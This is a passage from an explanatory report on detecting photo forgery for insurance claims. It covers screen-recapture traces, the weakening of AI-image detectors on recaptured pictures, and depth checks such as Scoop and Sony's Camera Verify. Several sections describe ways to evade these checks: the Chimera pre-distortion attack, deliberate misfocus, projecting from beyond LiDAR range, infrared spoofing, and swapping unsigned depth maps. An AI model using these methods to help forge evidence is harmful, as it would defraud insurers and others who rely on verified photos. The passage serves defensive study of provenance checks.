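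Liu and colleagues also distinguish recaptures by their effect. Suppose the householder photographed the flood with an old phone that doesn't sign, and her insurer accepts only signed photos. She opens the picture on a laptop and photographs the laptop with her sister's Pixel. The new photo is a recapture whatever it looks like. If the keyboard is in the frame, it misleads nobody. If the picture fills the frame and the insurer can't tell that it was shown on a laptop, the new photo is a misleading recapture, although the flood was real. It becomes a malicious recapture if she first edits the picture to show the water higher up the doors.

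Detection software can at most recognise that a picture is a photograph of a screen. That doesn't prove fraud, so an insurer who gets an alert should ask for the original file and an explanation.

### Whether people notice

Liu and colleagues tested whether people can recognise a misleading recapture. They showed 43 adults 16 photos each in random order, of which eight were ordinary photographs and eight were full recaptures from large, high-quality televisions. Each participant sat alone with a 14-inch laptop, read definitions of both kinds and labelled every photo as original or recaptured.

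Participants were right 50.15% of the time on average, about what coin tosses would give. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45.9% to 54.4%, so any real ability to tell these photos apart must have been slight. Most participants said they had no confidence in their answers. About 44% of them got exactly eight right, a score that guessing would produce only about 20% of the time. This may be because some people found nothing suspicious and called nearly every photo original, which also gives a score of about eight.

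The participants were all students at the researchers' university, with an average age of 24, and they judged 16 photos that the team had chosen. A claims investigator who enlarges each photo on a big monitor might do better. The team didn't test projections, prints or partial recaptures, which may be easier to spot. But the test was easier than real life in one respect, because the participants knew that some photos were recaptures. An insurer who opens a flood photo with a valid signature has less reason to be suspicious.

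### The traces a screen leaves

Software can look for traces that people overlook. Many arise because a screen is a grid of tiny lights, which on many models switch on and off rapidly.

The best-known trace is moiré, a pattern of broad stripes or ripples that appears when two fine grids overlap, in this case the screen's pixels and the camera's photodiodes. Suppose 19 screen pixels cover the same width on the sensor as 20 photodiodes. If one photodiode lies over the centre of a screen pixel, the tenth photodiode after it lies over the dark gap between two pixels, and the twentieth lies over a centre again. The photo then shows a stripe every 20 of its own pixels, although neither grid has a pattern that wide.

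*Chimera* (Park, Vilesov and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition for stripes, which can appear when the screen's grid, as the lens projects it onto the sensor, repeats more often than once every two photodiodes. Cameras have more green photodiodes than red or blue ones, so the stripes differ between colours, and a plain grey area may come out streaked with red, green and blue.

Real objects with fine, regular patterns can cause moiré too. *Fabric Image Demoiréing Benchmark from Synthesis to Restoration* (2026) found that moiré from a screen stays largely the same when the picture on the screen changes, whereas moiré from cloth follows the weave and the folds. In the flood photo, ripples running across the sky, the brickwork and the water alike would be a strong sign of a screen, but ripples confined to a neighbour's net curtain would mean little.

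Screen flicker leaves a second trace, as *Combined Flicker-banding and Moiré Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains. Many screens control their brightness by switching their light on and off faster than the eye can follow, and a phone's sensor records a picture row by row. If the sensor takes 20 milliseconds to get from the top row to the bottom, a screen that flashes 240 times a second will flash about five times in that period. With a short exposure, the photo shows about five bright bands with dark ones between them.

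The photo also loses detail. A 4K television has 8.3 million pixels, so a 50-megapixel photo of it can't contain more than about 8 megapixels of detail, and the camera's lens blurs that a little. Colours shift because the picture is processed twice, first when it is made and again in the phone that photographs the screen, and the tint of the screen's light adds to the shift. Each screen pixel has separate red, green and blue parts, which can leave coloured fringes along sharp edges. *CMA* (2024), a method for detecting photographed documents, uses such colour errors around printed characters and finds them strong even in recaptures without moiré. On Mill Street, the characters might be house numbers or a street sign.

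A careful fraudster can weaken most of these traces. *Through the Lens* (Tariq, Heo and colleagues, 2025) notes that moiré is less intense on OLED screens than on LCDs and fades as the camera moves away. But OLED screens can flicker, which can leave bands in a photo, while the LCDs that Zhu and colleagues used produced none. To weaken the bands, a fraudster with an OLED television could lengthen the exposure so that each row of the sensor averages over several flashes. He can also check each photo on his phone and retake it until he sees no stripes.

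A forger who photographs a screen has to prevent moiré and flicker bands before taking the picture. Zhu and colleagues have built software that removes both together, but running it on a signed photo would change the pixels and invalidate the signature.

### Detectors and unfamiliar pictures

Early detectors measured a few traces chosen by their designers. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that caught more than 99% of recaptures by measuring blur along sharp edges, but its developers had tested it only on LCDs under controlled conditions. Most recent detectors are neural networks that learn the differences between recaptures and original photos from thousands of examples.

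Sood and colleagues built a network of this kind to stop people forwarding photographs of private images from dating apps. It runs on the phone and first shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels. A 12-megapixel photo is about 4,000 pixels wide, so each pixel of the small copy covers about 18 pixels of the original's width, and stripes 20 pixels apart would largely vanish. Such a detector has to rely on coarser signs, such as uneven brightness or shifted colours, which a fraudster can reduce by adjusting the screen and the room lights.

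Networks can also learn features of their training photos that have little to do with screens. In *Receipt Replay OOD*, Vinogradov (2026) trained three detectors on photographs of identity documents, then tested them on 497 genuine photographs of shop receipts and 804 recaptures. The detectors were scored by ROC AUC, the chance that a detector finds a randomly chosen recapture more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine photo, so guessing would score 50%. On identity documents, all three scored between 87% and 90%. On receipts, one fell to 48% and another to 65%, while the third, built on a general-purpose vision model called DINOv2, reached 82%. A flooded street resembles a passport much less than a receipt does, so a detector's advertised accuracy may not apply to an insurer's photos.

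Even a detector that works as advertised can produce mostly false alarms when recaptures are rare. Sood and colleagues list VeraSnap, a commercial capture app, as having more than 96% accuracy and a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose an insurer uses a detector with about these rates on 10,000 photos received after a flood, 100 of them recaptures. The detector catches 96 of the recaptures and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine photos, so only about one flag in six is correct. The insurer could use the flags to decide whom to ask for a second photo, taken from a few steps to the side, but they are not reliable enough to justify refusing a claim.

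### AI detectors after recapture

If the picture on the television came from an image generator, a detector of AI images might still catch it. But these detectors often rely on fine patterns that generators leave in the pixels, and photographing a screen blurs those patterns and covers them with the camera's noise.

*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how copying affects detectors of generated images, using 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images that included pictures of floods. The team scanned prints and photographed prints, screens and projections. Of 17 detectors, 16 became worse at recognising generated images. DIRE recognised 90% of the generated originals but 1% of their copies, and the best detector overall fell from 94% to 64%. Both still recognised at least 96% of the real photographs, so their usual mistake was to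 accept a fake. The 192 people tested also did worse on altered images, but they improved after seeing a few labelled examples, which suggests that insurers could train their staff to spot fakes.

Detectors built on newer vision models still miss more copies than originals. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) used the same collection to test simple detectors built on large general-purpose models. The two that held up best recognised 93% and 94% of the generated originals, but 65% and 72% of the copies. SAFE, a specialised detector, fell from 79% to 7%.

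Deepfake detectors show a similar decline on videos filmed from a screen. Tariq and colleagues used two phones to film real and fake videos playing on four monitors, and the performance of 15 detectors fell by 10.7% on average and by 25.4% in the worst case. Removing the moiré first lowered accuracy by a further 6.1% on average, perhaps because the software also removed traces that the detectors needed. So an insurer who suspects a recapture should test the picture without removing the moiré.

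### Preparing a fake for the camera

An ordinary recapture makes AI detectors less effective but leaves traces that a recapture detector can find, so an insurer who runs both can catch most fakes. Park and colleagues designed Chimera to evade both by altering the picture before it is displayed on the screen, so that the photograph of it looks like a photograph of a real scene.

The attacker first photographs at least several hundred pictures from his own screen with his own camera. A neural network learns from these pairs to predict how any picture will look after this screen and camera have changed it. A second network then learns to make the opposite changes in advance. If the screen makes grey walls slightly blue, for example, the second network makes them slightly yellow. Writing *g* for everything the screen and camera do to a picture *I*, the second network approximates the inverse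 *g*⁻¹, so that

*g*(*g*⁻¹(*I*)) ≈ *I*

The attacker displays the altered picture, photographs it and gets a valid signature on something close to the picture he started with.

Park and colleagues tested this with an iPhone 12 and a MacBook screen, against three recapture detectors. Two were versions of a network that examines colours and fine detail separately, and the third looked for moiré.

| Recapture detector | Genuine photos it accepted | Ordinary recaptured fakes it caught | Chimera fakes it caught |
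|---|---|---|---|
| TwoB_DCT | 83% | 96% | 47% |
| TwoB_DWT | 87% | 95% | 28% |
| MoireDet | 92% | 81% | 5% |

The first column shows that the detectors wrongly flagged between 8% and 17% of genuine photographs as recaptures. Earlier versions tended to classify any blurred photo as a recapture, so an honest householder with shaking hands would have looked like a fraudster. Park and colleagues reduced this error by including blurred photos in the training data.

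Blur also helps the attacker. In a second set-up, with an industrial camera 80 centimetres from a monitor, MoireDet was 95.5% accurate when the screen was in perfect focus. When the team focused the lens at 45 centimetres, accuracy fell to 50.1% on unaltered pictures and 21.5% on altered ones. Slight misfocus smooths away the screen's pixel grid before it reaches the sensor. Too much blur spoils the picture, but people might accept some softness in a photo taken in the rain.

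The main test combined a recapture detector with FatFormer, an AI-image detector. Fewer than 1% of ordinary recaptured fakes passed both, compared with about 14% of Chimera's in the best case for the attacker. Most of Chimera's fakes still failed because FatFormer recognised about two thirds of them. But a fraudster with similar detectors can test his photos in private and send the insurer only one that passes. At a 14% pass rate, he would need about seven independent attempts on average.

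Chimera is fitted to one screen and one camera in a fixed position relative to each other. That would hinder someone supplying forgeries to thousands of people, but a householder defrauding his insurer needs only one phone and one television. Training the networks takes some skill, though Park's team has published its code. The researchers also cropped each photo to the displayed picture. Cropping a signed photo would at least replace the phone's signature with an editing program's record, so the fraudster would have to fill the frame exactly. Some of the results had visible flaws.

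The fakes were pictures of cats, horses and churches from StyleGAN2, an image generator several years old. Chimera corrects colours and edges whatever the subject, and it still worked on 2,000 generated faces without retraining. Recent generators would probably make the attack stronger. Ding and colleagues found that most AI-image detectors perform close to chance on images from these generators, which would leave an attacker with only the recapture detector to beat.

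### Attack and defence in 2026

Defenders can train their detectors on Chimera's output. When Park and colleagues did this, one detector caught 96% of the adjusted fakes photographed from the MacBook but only 49% of those photographed from a monitor that wasn't in its training data. A defender would need training examples from a very wide range of screens, and manufacturers keep releasing new ones.

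The researchers also suggest watching for phones that take unusually many recaptures, since the attack requires hundreds of practice shots. A Pixel would have to keep this count itself, because its single-use keys prevent anyone else from linking its photos. A fraudster could perhaps avoid the count by taking the practice shots in an app that doesn't check for recaptures.

These results favour a careful attacker over any detector that has only the finished picture. A detector that costs little to run is still worth having, because many fraudsters will photograph the nearest screen without thinking about moiré, but a clean result does little to rule out a careful one. An insurer could reasonably use the detector to pick out insurance claims for a closer look, but should not count a clean result as evidence that claim 4 holds.

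Prints are even harder to detect than screens, because paper has no grid of lights and doesn't flicker. Prints leave other traces, such as ink dots and a narrower range of colours, but these vary with the printer and the paper. *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara, 2026) presented an attack in August that used printed images to get past both detectors that examine only the picture and detectors that also measure depth. Its proposed defence uses the two slightly different views that many phone sensors already record to work out how far away each part of the scene is, rather than looking for better traces of paper or pixels.

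## Checking the scene with LiDAR and other depth measurements

A sensor that measures distance can detect a television's flat screen, whatever it shows, without looking for stripes, flicker bands or ink dots. It produces a depth map, an image whose pixels hold distances from the camera instead of colours. On the real Mill Street, the map might put the nearest doorstep at 4 metres and a parked van at 15. If the householder had photographed the flood on a television a couple of metres away, the map would put both at about 2 metres.

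Some devices measure distance by sending out light and timing its return. Others compare two views of the same scene. The method affects how reliable the depth measurements are in sunlight, at a distance and on wet surfaces, all of which an insurer can expect in photos of a flood.

### Timing light

The LiDAR scanner on Apple's Pro phones is a direct time-of-flight sensor. It emits pulses of infrared light and times how long each takes to come back. If the round trip takes a time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, the distance is

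*d* = *ct* / 2

A LiDAR pulse returns from a door 8 metres away after 53 billionths of a second, and from a door one centimetre further back 67 trillionths of a second later. One pulse brings back too few photons to measure that difference, so the sensors typically emit many pulses and look for the moment when the most photons arrive. Sunlight also contains infrared photons, which arrive at random moments and can hide a weak return. A door at 8 metres sends back about a sixteenth of the light that it would at 2 metres. Liu and colleagues found that phone sensors reach about 8 metres.

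When light from the phone's LiDAR hits still water at a shallow angle, the water reflects it away from the phone like a mirror, so the depth map of a genuine flood may have gaps where the water is.

Samsung's Galaxy S20 Plus has an indirect time-of-flight sensor. It emits light whose brightness rises and falls millions of times a second and measures how far the returning wave lags behind the outgoing one. If *φ* is the lag as an angle in radians and *f* is the number of brightness cycles per second, then

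*d* = *cφ* / (4π*f*)

A lag of one full cycle looks the same as no lag, so the distance readings repeat. At 20 million cycles a second (20 MHz) they repeat every 7.5 metres, and a door 9 metres away gives the same reading as one at 1.5 metres. A higher frequency gives finer measurements, but the readings repeat sooner, every 1.5 metres at 100 MHz. Makers can combine several frequencies to rule out most false distances.

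Some light also takes a longer path to the sensor, perhaps bouncing off a door and then a wet wall before reaching the phone. A direct sensor can register this later light separately. An indirect sensor measures the sum of the two waves, whose lag falls between theirs, so it reports a distance at which there may be no object.

### Two viewpoints inside one lens

A camera can also measure distance without emitting light. Many sensors have pixels that receive light from only the left or the right half of the lens, and the autofocus compares the two views. An object appears at slightly different positions in them, and engineers call the shift disparity. Writing *Z* for the distance, *f* for the focal length this time, and *B* for the gap between the two viewpoints,

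*Z* = *fB* / disparity

The formula measures disparity relative to a very distant object, and software corrects for wherever the lens is focused.

Take a 50-millimetre lens with viewpoints 10 millimetres apart. A doorstep 2 metres away shifts by a quarter of a millimetre on the sensor, and one 20 metres away by a fortieth. If the camera can measure the shift to within a thousandth of a millimetre, it places the near doorstep to within 8 millimetres but the far one only to within 80 centimetres. The distance is ten times as great and the error a hundred times, because the error grows with the square of the distance:

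error in *Z* ≈ *Z*² × (error in disparity) / (*fB*)

A large camera can therefore recognise a nearby television easily, even if it measures distances at the end of the street poorly. Phones have much smaller lenses. With a focal length of 7 millimetres and viewpoints 1.6 millimetres apart, the same error in the shift would make a distance of 2 metres uncertain by more than 30 centimetres. A phone would have to measure the shift far more precisely, or average over many pixels, to tell a flat print from a shallow scene.

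This method works in bright sunlight, which can make a time-of-flight sensor fail. But it needs visible detail to compare, so it can measure almost no depth on a blank white wall, and it works poorly in the dark, where a time-of-flight sensor works well.

### Flat walls and flat screens

A check that rejected every flat scene would reject many genuine photographs. After a flood, for example, an insurer receives pictures of stained walls, ruined floors and ceilings, letters, receipts and builders' estimates, all of which are as flat as a television screen.

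Liu and colleagues built a system, also called Scoop, that checks whether a scene has the shape it appears to have in the photo. For a photo of a wall, the two match because the wall looks flat and the depth sensor measures a flat surface. A photo of a television showing Mill Street appears to show a deep street, but the sensor measures a flat panel.

Scoop uses a neural network, trained on photographs paired with measured depth maps, to estimate the distance of every pixel from the colours alone. The team photographed a television twice, once with its frame visible and once with the picture filling the shot. Every network the team tried estimated the depth of the displayed scene as if it were real when the frame was out of shot, while the networks' estimates showed a flat panel when the frame was visible. People in the team's user study had also failed to spot recaptures. The network's error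 is useful because Scoop needs to estimate the depth that a deceived viewer would perceive.

### How Scoop compares the two maps

The camera stores its measured depth map in the photo's provenance record. When somebody opens the photo in Scoop's viewer, the software estimates a second depth map from the picture using a network called Depth Pro. It then converts each map into a point cloud, a set of 3D points, one for each pixel.

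Subtracting one cloud from the other would not work. The measured map is accurate but coarse and noisy. The estimated map is detailed, and usually gets the shape of a single object right, but it can place that object at quite the wrong distance. Scoop therefore compares shapes, one surface at a time. It divides the measured cloud into regions by starting at a point and adding neighbours for as long as the surface continues smoothly. A house front might become one region and a parked car another. For each region it takes the same pixels from the estimated cloud and tries to match them in up to three ways:

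1. It divides the estimated points into regions too. If they form a single surface, the maps agree and the check of that region ends.
2. If they form several surfaces, it looks at the largest. If that one covers nearly all of the region, for example more than 90%, Scoop treats the rest as noise and accepts the match.
3. Otherwise it moves and turns one set of points, without resizing it, to see whether it can lay it over the other. This procedure can settle on a bad fit, so where the remaining error is large, a second method compares the overall geometry of the two sets.

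Scoop highlights in red any region that fails all three.

Suppose the householder sent a photograph of a television showing a flooded street. The measured cloud would contain a single region, the flat screen. In the estimated cloud, the same pixels would form separate surfaces for the water, the house fronts and the distant sky, and perhaps none of them would cover half the region. Moving or turning one cloud could not make the street match the flat screen, so the whole photo would turn red. If she had instead stood a cardboard figure of a neighbour in the real street, only the figure would turn red.

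The designers intended the highlights as a warning, not a verdict, because a photograph of a television can be innocent.

### What Scoop found, and what its 0.02% counts

No existing collection of photos combined recaptures with measured depth, so the team made its own. It has 122 scenes, 78 of which the team classed as recaptures and 44 as ordinary scenes. The team recorded each scene as a photo and as a ten-second video on both an iPhone 14 Pro and a Galaxy S20 Plus. For the recaptures, it used three televisions of 65 to 85 inches, a projector and cardboard cutouts of people. The scenes ranged from plain walls to crowded shelves and from near darkness to good light. The team had set Scoop's thresholds using other pictures, so Scoop was not tuned to these scenes.

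The 94.81% "accuracy" reported for the iPhone is the share of recaptures that Scoop caught. The paper gives a false positive rate of 0.02% for the iPhone, which Liu and colleagues defined in their presentation slides as the share of ordinary scenes wrongly identified as recaptures. They repeated the 0.02% figure in a magazine article in March 2026.

The 0.02% rate can't be right. It means one error in 5,000, but there were only 44 ordinary scenes, so a single error would give 2.3%. A count of video frames could be large enough, since 44 ten-second clips at 30 frames a second contain 13,200 frames, but the other published rates fit counts of whole scenes. The detection rates of 94.81%, 90.91% and 74.03% match 73, 70 and 57 out of 77, and 17.78% matches 8 out of 45. Together, the 77 and 45 make up the same 122 scenes, with one more scene counted as ordinary. One error in 45 is 0.022 as a fraction.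 Most likely, somebody rounded this to 0.02 and added a percent sign without multiplying by 100, and the true result is 2.2%.

| Phone | Size of depth map | Recaptures caught | Ordinary scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 768 × 432 | 94.81% (73 of 77) | 0.02% as published, probably 2.2% (1 of 45) |
| iPhone 14 Pro, reduced | 320 × 180 | 90.91% (70 of 77) | 17.78% (8 of 45) |
| Galaxy S20 Plus | 310 × 205 | 74.03% (57 of 77) | 17.78% (8 of 45) |

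The team's user-study photos support this reading. Scoop on the iPhone caught all eight recaptures but wrongly flagged one of the eight originals (12.5%). If those originals belonged to the larger collection, the one error in that collection is probably the same photo.

Even the corrected figure is only a rough guide. With one error in 45, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 12%, so an insurer checking 10,000 photos could get anywhere from ten false alarms to more than a thousand.

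With its depth maps reduced to a similar resolution, the iPhone flagged as many ordinary scenes as the Galaxy did, so coarse maps alone could account for the Galaxy's false alarms. Most of these false alarms came from scenes filled with flat surfaces, where the estimated map showed fine relief that the coarse measured map lacked. Photos of flood-stained walls show this kind of scene. But the iPhone with reduced maps caught 13 more recaptures than the Galaxy, which suggests the type of sensor or its calibration matters too. Apple aligns its depth sensor with the camera at the factory, whereas the team had to align Samsung's by hand. The Galaxy did worst with reflective screens and with scenes that mixed displays and real objects, where light could bounce along several paths.

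Scoop is also slow. On a powerful server, it took an average of 69 seconds to compare the maps for a full-resolution iPhone photo, so 10,000 photos would take about eight days on one such server. Using reduced maps cut the comparison to three seconds but caused the extra false alarms. The measured map added 648 kilobytes to an iPhone photo, about a quarter of the photo's size.

### Ten recaptures among ten thousand photos

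Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 signed photos with depth maps after a flood, and 10 of them are recaptures. Suppose its depth check catches 95% of recaptures and flags 2% of genuine photos. These rates are illustrative, though not far from Scoop's probable results on the iPhone. On average, the check catches 9.5 recaptures and wrongly flags 200 of the 9,990 genuine photos, so about one in 22 flagged photos is a recapture.

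The same calculation in odds shows that the check's main weakness is its false alarm rate. Before the check, the odds that a given photo is a recapture are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A recapture is 47.5 times as likely as a genuine photo to raise a flag (95% divided by 2%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 47.5, to about 1 to 21. Raising the catch rate to 100% would barely change this, but reducing the false alarms would change it a great deal, so a misplaced decimal point in Scoop's false positive rate matters.

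| Catch rate and false alarm rate | Recaptures flagged | Genuine photos flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 2% | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| 95% and 0.02% | 9.5 | 2 | 83% |
| 74.03% and 17.78% (Galaxy S20 Plus) | 7.4 | 1,776 | 0.4% |

At the rates in the first row, an insurer who believed the second row and refused every flagged claim would turn away about 21 honest householders for every fraudster. The check is more reliable when it passes a photo than when it flags one. At the same rates, a photo that passes has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a recapture, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. That estimate assumes that fraudsters photograph televisions much as the researchers did and don't adapt to the check.

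A second picture taken from a step to one side would help with the 200 or so flagged photos, because a one-metre step makes *B* in the formula for two viewpoints a hundred times larger than the gap inside the 50-millimetre lens. In a 12-megapixel phone photo with a focal length of about 2,800 pixels, a door 5 metres away would then shift by 560 pixels and a lamp post 20 metres away by 140. If the phone were photographing a television 2 metres away, the door and the lamp post would both shift by 1,400 pixels. A fraudster could display a second generated picture from the new viewpoint, but the distance of every object in the street would have to be consistent between the two pictures.

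An honest householder may also be unable to take the second picture, because the water may have gone down by the time the insurer asks for it. A capture app could avoid this by requesting both pictures together.

### Sony's Camera Verify

Sony sells a depth check as a finished product. It has supplied its Camera Authenticity Solution to news organisations since 2023, and on 2 December 2026 it opened the part called Camera Verify to individual photographers. PHILE WEB's *ソニー、写真の“真正性”を公開できるサービス「Camera Verify」提供対象者拡大。生成AI未使用など来歴を検証・確認可能* (2026), a Japanese report from the launch event, says professionals had told Sony that people mistook their real photographs for AI images, and that some had to publish video of themselves at work to prove the photographs were real.

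The camera records depth information at the moment of exposure, according to Pageau (2026), *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*. The photographer later uploads the picture, and Sony issues a report with its own web address, which she can send to a client or an insurer. The report can show that the picture came from a Sony camera, when the photographer took it, how she edited it, and whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat surface such as a print or a screen.

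Sony's cameras get their depth information from the autofocus system, according to Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus*, which suggests that they compare two viewpoints inside one lens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* page for news organisations says that the sensor captures the image and the depth information along a single light axis. Anything that covers the lens therefore also covers the depth measurement. This is a security advantage over a phone, where the LiDAR scanner has its own opening beside the camera. In principle, a fraudster with a phone could stand in a dry Mill Street and fix a tiny screen and a magnifying lens over the camera alone, so that the camera recorded a flood while the LiDAR measured a real street.

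The same page promises "a high degree of accuracy" but gives no error rates. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* page for photographers and the launch coverage don't give any either, so an insurer can't do the calculation above for Sony's check. Sony concedes that the check sometimes reaches no result. Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, says this may happen in some conditions, and PHILE WEB attributes it to shooting conditions without listing them. By the formula for two viewpoints, the check should be hardest for distant scenes, wide-angle lenses with small apertures and subjects without detail.

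Sony's checking method is also secret, but a forger can still experiment. He needs one of ten compatible cameras, a signing licence at $24.99 a year, and report credits, which cost $7.99 a month for thirty. He could then photograph a screen in thirty different ways and learn which photographs pass.

A photo's depth result applies to the scene as the camera recorded it, and the photographer may have edited the picture since. At the launch, Sony's site compared an edited JPEG with a small copy of the original stored in the file and marked where somebody had added or removed objects, such as a sign. PHILE WEB reports that the photographer can hide the original from the report but not these marks. If photographers could hide the marks too, a householder could photograph a dry street, paint in water and send the insurer a report that correctly described the subject as three-dimensional.

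According to a footnote on Sony's page for photographers, Camera Verify does not check whether claims about what a photo shows are true. The depth check is evidence for claim 4, that the camera faced the scene itself, but not for claim 7, that a flood reached Mill Street.

### Ways past a depth check

The simplest obstacle is distance, because a phone's depth sensor gives no reliable reading beyond 8 metres, and many of the doors in a genuine photo of Mill Street would be further away than that. Liu and colleagues consider the range sufficient for most indoor recaptures because a screen that filled the picture from further away would have to be enormous and expensive. This is true for a phone's main camera, which covers a width of about 12 metres at a distance of 8. But a lens with five times the magnification covers only about 2.4 metres, which an ordinary projector can fill. A fraudster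 could project a picture of a flood in a village hall, photograph it from 9 metres away and get an empty depth map, much as an honest householder would from her upstairs window. The insurer could guard against this by trusting depth results only for photos from the main camera, provided the phone signs an accurate zoom setting.

Flat subjects are a harder limit, because a flat object and a photograph of it have the same shape. Liu's team gives the example of a signed contract that has been digitally altered and displayed on a screen. The sensor measures a flat surface, the network identifies a flat sheet of paper, and Scoop detects nothing wrong. An inflated builder's estimate would pass in the same way. So would a photograph of a kitchen wall with a false tide mark, whether the fraudster displayed the whole wall on a television or pasted a printed stain onto a real wall.

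He can also choose a flood picture of a nearly flat scene. A head-on view of a terrace, cropped closely around the doors, has little depth beyond the doorway recesses. Scoop might accept it, because it checks whether the shapes in the two depth maps match but not whether the distances do. A long view down the flooded street would be much harder to pass off. An insurer who relies on depth maps should therefore prefer photographs taken at an angle to the houses.

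Solid models get past the check if they have the right shape. Liu and colleagues do not claim that Scoop detects them, and accept that a refined life-size model would deceive it. They expect the third comparison to reject a miniature, because that comparison does not resize either set of points. But Scoop tries the third comparison only when the first two have failed. The front of a doll's house is flat in the measured map and looks flat in the picture, so the first comparison would probably accept it. Scoop could close this gap by comparing sizes directly, but the prototype does not do this. A fraudster could also stage the flood in the real street, and then every depth sensor would measure a genuine scene.

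Somebody could also send false signals to the sensor. An infrared source that answered a direct sensor's pulse early would make a surface look nearer than it is, and a late answer could make it look further away. Making a television screen measure like a street would require a different delay for each part of the depth map, in step with the phone's pulses. Spoiling the measurement takes much less skill. A strong infrared lamp could drown out the returning light and leave the map full of gaps, and sunshine on wet ground might do the same to an honest householder's photo. If the insurer accepts photos without a depth result like any others, a fraudster needs only to make the check fail, but rejecting them penalises people whose street flooded on a sunny day.

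### Whether the signature covers the depth map

A depth map is only a small image in the file, so if the device's signature does not cover it, the fraudster can photograph a television and replace the map afterwards. He could make the new map by running Depth Pro, or a similar network, on the finished picture, and it would agree with Scoop's own estimate almost perfectly. An examiner might notice that the map lacked the noise of a real sensor, but the fraudster could add some.

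In Scoop's design, the depth map is part of the photo's provenance record, so any later change to it would show up. Editing programs may remove depth values but never add or alter them. If the householder blurs a neighbour's face or somebody pastes in an object, the program sets the depth of those pixels to zero. After a paste, Scoop would find a patch with no depth where the picture shows a solid object.

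Sony's documents are less explicit about whether the signature covers the depth information. The newsroom page says that the camera adds the depth information to the image along with the digital signature, and Alpha Universe, Sony's site for its camera users, describes the camera embedding both at the moment of capture. Neither description establishes that the depth information is signed, though leaving it unsigned would defeat the purpose of recording it.

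Apple's published design for its new mode does not include a signed depth map. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes in formal notation what the sensor and the Secure Enclave sign, and the description does not mention distance. Apple could perhaps add the LiDAR scanner that its Pro phones have had since 2020, but the camera sensor can authenticate only its own readings. The LiDAR scanner would need its own key; otherwise its readings would pass through the phone's ordinary software before being signed.

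The same weakness would affect an Android phone that signed depth maps the way the Pixel 10 signs pictures. An attacker who had taken over the operating system, as Buchanan did, could supply a generated picture of Mill Street and a matching depth map. Scoop's designers assume that the camera is trustworthy. The depth map adds nothing unless the pixels came from the device's sensor (claim 3) and the distances came from its depth sensor.

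An insurer also needs software that can read the depth map. Liu and colleagues urge the industry to standardise depth data within C2PA, so that any checking tool could use it whatever the make of the device. For now, an insurer checking a photo from a Sony camera depends on Sony to read the depth data and report what it finds.

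## Staged scenes, framing and false captions

Suppose the insurer has checked claims 1 to 6 and found nothing wrong, so a genuine phone did photograph Mill Street on 3 March. But the policy covers river flood damage, and the householder's account of a river flood may still be false. She may have arranged the scene, chosen a misleading view of it, or described it wrongly.

### Arranged scenes

If the water in Mill Street was only knee-deep and stayed out of the houses, the householder could still fake flood damage by draping a ruined carpet from her garage over the front step and photographing it. A friend kneeling in the brown water would appear to be standing in it up to his waist. If her car was safe in another town, she could put copies of its number plates on a scrapped car of the same model and colour and photograph that in the street. The phone would sign all of these pictures correctly,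 and they would pass a depth check.

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) describes a case of staging. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle published an article vouching for photographs of fairies that two girls had taken in West Yorkshire. He had sent the negatives to Kodak, whose technicians refused to certify them but agreed that they showed no signs of faking. He considered whether the fairies were posed cardboard drawings, but rejected the idea because people who knew one of the girls trusted her, and because his investigator had tested her drawing and found her fairies uninspired. Sixty years later the women admitted that they had posed cardboard drawings.

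Conan Doyle would have learned roughly the same from a valid signature as he did from Kodak. He had to judge the rest from the girl's character and her drawing, and he judged wrongly. A depth map might have helped, since Scoop can detect a flat cardboard figure in a real scene, but a depth map would not have exposed a child in a costume.

### Fenton's two photographs

In 1855, during the Crimean War, Roger Fenton photographed a dirt road with cannonballs all over it. He called the picture "The Valley of the Shadow of Death". In a second photograph, taken from the same camera position, the road is clear. The essayist Susan Sontag thought it obvious that Fenton had found the road empty and put the cannonballs there.

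The documentary film-maker Errol Morris did not think it obvious which picture came first, and he describes his attempt to find out in Radiolab's *In the Valley of the Shadow of Doubt* (2012). Sontag's account requires the clear road to have been photographed first. If it was photographed second, soldiers might have cleared the road between the two exposures, because armies commonly collected spent cannonballs to fire back.

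Fenton's letters and soldiers' journals didn't settle the order of the two photographs. Morris interviewed five historians. Two thought the picture of the clear road came first, two thought it came second, and the fifth kept switching between the two views. Morris then travelled to the Crimea, found the spot where Fenton had stood and worked out that the camera had faced north. He borrowed a cannonball from a museum and photographed it there at different times of day, hoping that its shadows would match one of the pictures better than the other. The test was inconclusive because he didn't know how cloudy it had been in 1855, and what looked like shadows in the old prints may have been printing flaws.

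Dennis Purcell, an optical engineer whom Morris knew, worked out the order of the two pictures by switching back and forth between them on a computer for hours. He noticed five small rocks on the bank to the left of the road. In the picture with the cannonballs on the road, the rocks lie eight or nine inches further down the slope. Rocks roll downhill, so that picture was taken later. Morris concludes that Fenton and his helpers kicked the rocks loose while picking up cannonballs along the verges.

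Nobody had doubted that both photographs were genuine. Either picture alone shows some rocks on a bank, and the order in which they were taken could be worked out only by comparing them and seeing which rocks had moved downhill. Morris also had to know that cannonballs were salvaged to see why the order mattered.

If Fenton had used an iPhone 18 Pro in reference mode, signed timestamps would have made the order of the two pictures certain without the trip, as long as the phone had fetched a new early token after the first picture's late one. The order rules out soldiers clearing the road between the two pictures, but it doesn't establish who moved the cannonballs. Soldiers collecting them from the hillside could perhaps have dropped them on the road first. Morris's explanation is more likely, since the camera was there, but it is an inference about people whom neither picture shows. Purcell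 doubted that the matter was closed. In a postscript by Morris that History News Network (2007) reproduces, Purcell imagines a reader writing in with a third photograph.

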